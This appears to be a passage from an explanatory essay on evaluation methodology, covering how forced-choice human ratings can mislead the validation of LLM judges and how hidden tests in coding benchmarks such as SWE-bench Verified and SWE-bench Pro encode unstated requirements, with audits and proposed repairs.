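Before relying on an automated judge, an evaluator usually checks it against human ratings. Several people rate each output in a sample, the evaluator keeps the majority label, and the judge rates the same outputs. The hit rate is the share of outputs on which the two labels match, though some evaluators report Cohen's kappa instead. The judge with the highest agreement then rates thousands of outputs that no person will check.

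Most of these checks use forced choice, which allows each rater only one rating per item. A rater who finds two ratings reasonable has to pick one, and a judge that would also rate both as reasonable may pick the other. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forced choice can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. The paper uses "rating indeterminacy" to mean that an item has more than one reasonable rating.

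### From reasonable ratings to recorded ones

Suppose a user asked an assistant to "clean up this spreadsheet", and the assistant tidied the formatting and deleted duplicate rows. Raters answer Yes or No to the question "Did the assistant do what the user asked?" Some think the request clearly covered the deletion, some think it clearly didn't, and others find both answers reasonable. A rater's response set contains every answer they find reasonable, so here it is Yes alone, No alone, or both.

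Guerdan and colleagues model the recorded ratings as

O = F E θ*

- **θ\*** is the distribution of underlying response sets, meaning the share of raters who would hold each set if they answered carefully.
- **E** is the error matrix. For each underlying set, it gives the probability that a rater reports each possible set, for example because they overlooked an option. If nobody makes mistakes, it changes nothing.
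- **F** is the forced-choice matrix. For each reported set, it gives the probability of picking each option when only one is allowed.
- **O** is the share of raters who pick each option. A forced-choice evaluation records only this.

In the table, nobody makes mistakes, and a judge that rates the item many times has the same response sets as people. The judge and the people differ only in how they choose when several ratings are reasonable.

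| Answers found reasonable | Share of people and of the judge's ratings | People who pick Yes | Judge's ratings that pick Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Yes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Only No | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 35% | 65% |

People pick Yes 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 35% of the time, and the judge picks it 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of the time. The majority label is No and the judge's most common answer is Yes, so the judge fails this item. Yet people and the judge both find each answer reasonable 75% of the time.

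A worse judge could pass. Suppose a second judge never rates both answers reasonable, and rates only Yes reasonable 35% of the time and only No the other 65%. The distribution of its forced choices matches people's exactly, so keeping every vote instead of the majority label wouldn't expose it either.

Guerdan and colleagues would instead compare how often people and the judge include each option in their response sets, and add up the squared differences. The first judge's error is 0. The second's is (0.75 − 0.35)² + (0.75 − 0.65)² = 0.17. Their recommended measure, the mean squared error (MSE), is the average of this error over all the items.

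Mistakes would change the example much less. If one in ten of the torn people overlooked the reading that includes deletion and reported only No, the share picking Yes would fall from 35% to 34%, and the share reporting Yes as reasonable would fall from 75% to 70%.

An evaluator can't recover the response sets from the forced choices alone. A 35% Yes rate could come from the people in the table, or from a group in which 35% are sure of Yes and 65% are sure of No. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning each rater has only one reasonable option.

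The calculation needs β, the share of people picking No who also find Yes reasonable. In the example, 65% of people pick No, including 40% of all people who find both answers reasonable but pick No, so β is 40/65, or about 0.62. Adding these people to the 35% who pick Yes gives 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.62 = 0.75, the correct share of people who find Yes reasonable.

### How often validation picks the wrong judge

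Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The tasks included judging whether a comment was toxic, whether a summary was fluent or factually consistent, and whether one sentence followed from another. The judges rated each item repeatedly in two formats, one asking for the best option and the other for every option that could reasonably apply.

The researchers then measured how well each judge would do two jobs. The first is filtering, in which an option counts as applying to an item if the share of response sets that include it is at least τ, a threshold the evaluator chooses. The second is estimating how many outputs have a property, such as toxicity.

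Standard forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. In an example on Guerdan and colleagues' code page, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice. On the fluency task, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. This happened even when the researchers assumed that people always considered only one rating reasonable, because the judges sometimes accepted more than one.

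The 31% is the largest loss, not a typical one, and sometimes the two methods chose the same judge. The figure also depends on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people. Guerdan and colleagues tried different values of β within the range they had measured for the judges. They applied the same value to every item in a task, although people are presumably torn less often about a blatant insult than about a borderline joke. The experiments therefore show that forced choice can seriously mislead an evaluator, but not how often this happens with real raters.

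The evidence for the judges' own differences is stronger, because the researchers could ask each judge in both formats. When a judge picked the negative option on the fluency task, it also found the positive one reasonable 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

Simulations with 50 artificial judges help to explain the errors. When people and judges leaned the same way on items where they were torn between ratings, selecting judges by any agreement measure worked about equally well. Forced-choice measures worked badly when people and judges leaned in opposite directions, as in the spreadsheet example. Rater error did less damage, but the simulated mistakes were unrelated to the differences between judges. If raters and a judge both tended to overlook the same reading of a request, that judge would look better than it is.

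### What a judge's choice can reflect

When an automated judge has no clear preference between two responses, its choice may depend on how the question is laid out. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, models asked to choose between "Response A" and "Response B" picked B about 60% to 69% of the time. An evaluator can detect this by swapping the order of the responses, but a changed answer doesn't show whether the judge found both acceptable or was careless.

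Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't settle this either. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate replies to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. This variation comes from random sampling during text generation, so a judge can vary between 3 and 4 out of 5 without identifying two readings. Response-set evaluation therefore has judges state directly which ratings are reasonable.

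Another approach uses the probability that the judge assigns to each possible rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean of this distribution consistently predicted human preferences better than the most likely rating did. The mean keeps information about close calls that the most likely rating discards, but it can also hide that the right rating depends on how the request is read. If a workbook deserves 5 under one reading and 1 under another, a judge that gives each rating half the probability has a mean of 3, the same as it would for a workbook that was mediocre under both readings.

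### Judges on questions without a consensus

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that give balanced answers are also balanced judges. They drew on ten datasets to collect about 900 questions that each have two defensible answers. The questions covered moral dilemmas, matters of taste, social norms, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems. Examples include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether parallel universes exist.

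Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, took on several roles. The researchers measured neutrality differently in each:

| Role | What counted as neutral |
|---|---|
| Answering the question | Calling it debatable or accepting both sides |
| Comparing two arguments | Declaring a tie |
| Scoring each argument separately from 0 to 10 | Giving both the same score |
| Judging a three-round debate | Declaring a tie |

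The models were generally most neutral when they answered the questions themselves. When they compared two arguments, neutrality fell for every model and on every dataset, even though the prompt allowed ties. When they scored the arguments separately, they became less neutral about taste, controversies and unsolved problems, but more neutral about which of two explanations best fitted a short story. Debate usually reduced neutrality.

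An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that gives even-handed answers will also judge even-handedly. But the fall in neutrality is weaker evidence that the judges favoured one side of the question. The prompts asked them to consider qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, so they may have chosen an argument because it was better. A person who thinks the question about live music has no right answer can still prefer one essay about it. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges paid attention to the quality of the reasoning and often declared ties when both arguments were well made.

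They also found that a judge called ties about equally often whichever models were debating. They suggest that judges keep their initial stance however persuasive the debaters are. The share of ties can't establish this, because a judge could call ties equally often while choosing different winners. To test this, an evaluator would need to check whether the same side kept winning when the quality of the arguments changed.

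Equal scores can also come from a coarse scale. Girrbach and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score the replies in each pair separately. It gave both replies the same score in about 43% of pairs on a five-point scale but only 27% on a ten-point scale, although GPT-4 had preferred one reply in every pair. The extra ties on the five-point scale don't mean the model was more neutral.

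A tie isn't always the right verdict, either. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether a question is open, and that a developer may want a model to take a position on some contested questions. For example, alcohol laws differ between countries, but a user who asks whether drinking is legal where they live needs a definite answer.

### Better ways to validate a judge

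Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to specify the rating task fully wherever possible. An evaluator could add a Maybe option and tell raters to choose it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable, instead of making them pick one. In the spreadsheet example, 25% would choose Yes, 25% No and 50% Maybe. The judge would get the same instructions. In the simulations, judges selected with one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those selected with three ratings per item on an underspecified one, so clear instructions can also save money.

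For tasks that can't be fully specified, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets from both people and judges and using MSE to compare them. This requires no extra calls to the judge if it answers only in this format. For people, the amount of work depends on the number of options. The researchers suggest that marking both answers to a Yes-or-No question may be easier than struggling to choose one. But a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, and raters have to consider each point separately. The researchers reduced their own five-point scales to two categories because eight ratings per item were too few to estimate so many possibilities. The method also doesn't cover continuous scales, such as a mark from 1 to 100.

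Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings can keep them and estimate β by collecting ratings in both formats on a small sample. In the experiments, about 100 paired ratings were enough to select judges almost as well as with full knowledge of β. But those experiments assumed one β for the whole task, so 100 ratings might be too few when some requests are much more ambiguous than others.

If the evaluator can't collect even a small new sample, they can compare the full distributions of human and judge ratings instead of the most common labels. This worked nearly as well as MSE until β reached roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The code page recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence for the comparison, but an earlier version of the paper preferred Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is therefore less clear which divergence is better than it is that using only the most common labels is a poor choice.

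All of these methods need ratings from several people per item. In the simulations, every measure tested selected poor judges on underspecified tasks when each item had only one to three ratings.

### When raters don't know what the user wanted

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a 2024 workshop paper, distinguishes two reasons an item may lack a single correct answer. A task is vague if a concept in it, such as "stereotype", is poorly defined. It is ambiguous if it doesn't give enough context to infer what the speaker meant. An evaluator can reduce vagueness by writing a better definition, but needs information about the user to reduce ambiguity about the user's intent.

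Response sets record that ambiguity without resolving it. In the example of 100 users, suppose every rater recognises both readings and so marks both Yes and No for either workbook. A judge that does the same gets a perfect validation score, an MSE of zero. But it can't help anyone choose between an assistant that always tidies only the formatting and one that always deletes duplicates. It rates them identically, although the first satisfies 60 users and the second 40.

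In a test of intent fidelity, forced choice might have helped, because a rater torn between answers may pick the one that fits the reading they think is more common. Guerdan and colleagues treat a torn rater's pick as a distortion to undo, which makes sense if the aim is to find out which ratings are defensible. But a response set loses the rater's guess about how common each reading is, since it treats a reading held by 95 users the same as one held by five. An evaluator could keep both kinds of information by asking raters to mark every reasonable answer and then to estimate the probability that the user would say Yes.

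An assistant or evaluator also needs that probability to weigh how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier payoff example, an assistant had to be more than 86% sure that the user wanted rows deleted. Setting τ at 0.86 would not enforce this rule, because the share of raters who find an answer reasonable is not the probability that the answer is correct. In the table above, 75% of raters find Yes reasonable and 75% find No reasonable, but the probabilities of two opposite answers can't add up to 150%.

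Raters can also all agree and still be wrong about what the user meant, like the outsiders who approved a deletion because none of them knew that the bookkeeper wanted to keep her rows. The error matrix doesn't cover this case because it describes slips that more care would prevent, and these raters were missing a fact.

An evaluator can test for this gap with a smaller set of requests whose users have recorded what they wanted. These should be real users, since simulated ones have their own rating biases. The judge would first see only the request and the output. If all 100 spreadsheet users receive the workbook with only the formatting tidied, any single verdict can match at most 60% of theirs. The evaluator would then give the judge background like that Malaviya and colleagues gave their raters, such as whether an auditor will need the rows. If agreement with the users stayed at 60%, either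 the background left out what mattered or the judge failed to use it. Having people rate the same outputs with the same background could help the evaluator tell which.

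## Hidden tests as a record of intent

The tests in a coding benchmark record what one developer decided to do about a request, which may not be what the person making the request wanted. Running the tests automatically seems to avoid disagreements between raters, but it only checks the code against that developer's decision.

### How an issue becomes a test

SWE-bench draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue that a developer later resolved through a pull request, a proposed change to the code that other developers can discuss before accepting it. The pull request supplies both the fix, known as the reference patch, and the tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, an agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but can't see the tests. To solve the task, it has to pass two sets of them:

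- tests that fail on the old code but pass once the developer's fix is in place
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which catch damage to the rest of the program

Suppose a bookkeeper asked a colleague to "clean up this spreadsheet", and the colleague tidied the formatting and moved the duplicate rows to a new sheet called "Archive". If an evaluator turned this exchange into a task with a hidden test, the agent would see only the bookkeeper's request, and the test would check for a sheet called "Archive".

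One SWE-bench task is almost this arbitrary. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that the code ignored a setting called `copy` and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent could reasonably respond by making the setting work, but the developers decided to phase it out. The hidden test requires a warning about this in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the fix, wording the agent never sees. An agent that makes the setting work fails the test, even though it may have done just what the user hoped for.

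### Screening out vague issues and unfair tests

To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons and chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

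One serious objection from any of the three developers was enough to remove a task. If each developer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks by mistake, this rule would remove 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). The 61.1% figure therefore probably overestimates the share of tasks with unfair tests. But the screening removed many real obstacles. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, and scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

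The screening also removed requests that could have shown how agents handle vagueness, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues later had to make issues vague for their test of clarifying questions.

### The audit of 138 difficult tasks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

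The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. It doesn't apply to all 500 tasks because the audit covered only those that o3 found difficult. The audit also wasn't designed to find tests that are too easy to pass, which would be more common among the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue didn't mention. One issue asked for pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, to read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it expects). The developer's fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. An agent that adds the feature but gives its function a different name fails before the tests can check whether the feature works, even though the name doesn't affect the diagrams users see.

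In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task didn't request. One task came from an issue about a function in the mathematics library SymPy that missed a solution to certain equations. The developer's pull request fixed this problem and two others, and the tests check all three fixes. Models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two. These tests penalise an agent for keeping to the request, even though unrequested changes are often unwelcome.

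### Memorised solutions

If a request doesn't determine a detail that the tests check, an agent may still guess it correctly from the project's naming conventions. It may also have seen the answer in training, because SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public and developers train models on large amounts of public code.

OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One involved the web framework Django, and its tests required a new setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. The score alone would make the model appear unusually good at understanding what the developers wanted.

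Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and in 20 of them the hidden tests require a name that the request doesn't give. Two agents carry out every request correctly. The first never guesses the right name and scores 80. The second has memorised half of the 20 fixes and scores 90. The ten-point gap comes from memorisation and doesn't measure which agent better understands requests.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 try to extract memorised answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model reproduced the developer's fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. However, GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to elicit them, so this doesn't show that the models use memorised answers in an ordinary test. The `edit_only` transcript is more direct evidence, but it covers only one task.

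*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of hidden names in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that an agent could not infer. Agents failed 80.6% of the time on parts of a program with such a test, and 48.4% of the time on comparable parts without one. The parts with such a test might also have been harder in other ways, so Ding removed hidden names one at a time from the reference solutions. The tests then stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases, even though the rest of the code was the developer's own.

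Removing the affected tests left the overall ranking of agents much the same, but within individual projects these tests changed scores and favoured agents that reproduced the developers' names. An evaluator could check whether an agent had memorised those names by changing them in both the reference solution and the tests. If the agent still writes `get_annotation` when the tests require another name, it is not getting the name from the request. It could still be following a common naming habit, so the check works best with unusual names.

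### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and adds written requirements to each issue. An independent audit published the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, examined 100 random tasks and found that many of the tests barely checked the requested behaviour. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. In another, the requested operator should mean "is not one of", but the tests require the result for "is one of" because the original developer had made that mistake.

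OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some flaws.

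The investigating agents could search each project's code, which helped them separate details that a programmer could find there, like the discoverable requirements in TiGanEval, from details that nobody could work out. In one broken task, the instructions show a line of text with one leading space but the tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

OpenAI also renamed one of its categories. In February, it described tests for unrequested behaviour as too wide, but in July it called the same kind of flaw an underspecified prompt, which suggests a different repair. In the SymPy task, an evaluator could delete the tests for the two extra fixes, which keeps the original request, or add those fixes to the request, which makes it match whatever the developer happened to do.

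In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing its overall findings without the verdict on each task. He argues that every published score should come with the results of any audit, a list of hidden requirements and a separate score on the cleaner tasks. Readers could then check whether one model leads another only on tasks with unfair tests.

### Repairing the instructions

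*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Most of the repairs concerned the software that runs the tests. The main defect in 141 tasks (19%) was a requirement missing from the instructions, and in 15 more the instructions contradicted the tests.

Dan and colleagues required that if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference patch adds, the instructions must state the behaviour, but not how the patch produces it. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents used the folder name, "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". The repaired instructions say to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems they compared solved the repaired task, though no system they had tried on the original version had solved it.

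They discarded a task if stating the missing detail would have given away the solution. They also had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original instructions nor the reference patch, write a solution from each repaired text, and used the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the repaired instructions are sufficient, though it doesn't prove that every reasonable solution would pass.

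Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which is strong evidence of skill at well-described programming work. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle the original issues, because the repairs removed ambiguities that the model would otherwise have had to resolve.

### Revealing only what the tests need

Detailed instructions can reveal more than the tests require. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares ways to disclose hidden names without giving away the solution. It treats which names to reveal and what to reveal about each one as separate choices.

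Its rule for choosing names, DefUse, looks at the code that the developer added and the tests that came with it. It reveals a name only if one of them defines it and the other uses it:

revealed names = [def(ΔC) ∩ use(ΔT)] ∪ [def(ΔT) ∩ use(ΔC)]

Here ΔC is the change to the code and ΔT is the change to the tests; def and use are the sets of new names that a change defines and uses, respectively. In the pyreverse task, the new code defines `get_annotation` and the tests use it, so DefUse reveals it. DefUse would leave out a helper function that the tests never refer to, because an agent could call it anything.

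For each name, the agent receives a "declaration" that gives the name, what kind of thing it is (such as a function or a class), which file it belongs in and whether that file is new. For a function, it also gives the signature, which shows what inputs the function takes. In one task, the declaration shows that a new file, `locale.py`, must contain the function `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`. A fuller hint for the same task, 13 times as long, also names the command to run, the language settings to prefer and the error to raise.

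The researchers compared DefUse with three broader rules on 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Doc2Feat reveals names that appear in both the new code and the new tests, even if neither defines them. The FEA rule reveals every newly defined component. The Pro rule imitates SWE-bench Pro's hints and reveals names throughout the changed code. Every rule used the same declaration format.

| Rule for choosing names | Names revealed per task | Solved by GPT-5.6 Luna | Solved by DeepSeek V4 Flash | Solved by MiniMax M2.5 |
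|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.8% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 69.5% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Doc2Feat | 4.8 | 70.2% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| FEA | 7.7 | 71.8% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Pro | 17.2 | 72.5% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, revealing 17.2 names instead of 1.2 raised the number of solved tasks only from 91 to 95. The two weaker models each solved 9 to 12 more tasks. The extra names may have clarified the request or shown these models how to build the solution, but we can't tell which from the solve rates.

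The differences are also uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per condition. In a second run without any hints, Luna solved 64.9% of tasks instead of 58.8%. That eight-task difference is twice the gap between DefUse and the Pro rule. Even the 14-task gain from DefUse could partly be chance, especially since revealing only the names, without the rest of the declaration, led to no gain over the second run.

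The evidence on fuller descriptions is even less stable. DeepSeek solved 19 of 68 tasks in one condition and 49 in another, although it received the declaration and the same two kinds of description in both. The hints had different layouts, and the paper warns against comparing the two results, so it is hard to tell how much the descriptions themselves help.

The paper also used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge how much of the solution each part of a hint revealed. Names and signatures scored zero, while the most detailed descriptions averaged 1.81 out of 3. But the judge's instructions defined names and signatures as revealing nothing, so the zeros are not an independent finding. A programmer who reads `get_best_parsable_locale` can tell that the developer's solution chooses the best option from a list.

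The logical argument for DefUse is stronger than these results. If a test calls a function by a name that the agent can't infer, the evaluator has to reveal the name or change the test. However, the paper overstates DefUse's scope by describing it as disclosing the full contract between code and tests. DefUse covers only names, so it would not reveal the exact warning in the scikit-learn task, the extra fixes in the SymPy task or the missing ending in "Sample".

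### Accepting more than one solution

In the spreadsheet example, an evaluator could make the test fair by adding "move duplicate rows to a sheet called Archive" to the request, but the task would then no longer measure whether the agent can work out what "clean up" means. The evaluator could instead keep the short request and accept any result that a reasonable user would accept.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses short, natural requests, which it contrasts with a SWE-bench Pro instruction that runs to 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code. Because the short requests leave names open, an AI agent adapts the tests to each submission, following methods that experts designed. The AI being tested therefore doesn't have to guess function names. But two submissions may be graded with different tests, and the agent that adapts the tests has to decide which solutions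 are reasonable, much as an automated judge does.

Evaluators can also rewrite the fixed tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) hid implementation hints in 56 of its 202 task descriptions and repaired some tests. One test had required a program to convert text the same way the developer's fix did, which the request didn't ask for. After the repair, three solutions by Claude Opus passed. Another test had checked only some of the required cases, and its repaired version rejected an incomplete solution that had previously passed.

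*SWE-sweep* (2026) reviews its tests against the rule that any reasonable fix should pass. For example, a test cannot require the exact wording of an error message unless the project promises that wording. Someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable, but the rule makes that decision explicit.

Tests that accept more solutions also need to catch more wrong ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. But each new test could introduce another unstated requirement, so someone has to check whether the rejected patches are wrong.

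People can make that check, but their verdicts vary too. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 patches by AI agents. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. That adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had previously accepted.

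Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for breaking other code, so they were judging more than whether a patch resolved the issue. They also represented the project rather than the person who had reported the issue. In the scikit-learn case, a maintainer might prefer the warning even if the user wanted the setting to work.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but it covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. With only 27 issues, METR's true rate could also be as high as 19%. To measure how often hidden tests reject work that users would accept, evaluators would need to review a larger random sample of failed patches and, where possible, ask the people who reported the issues.
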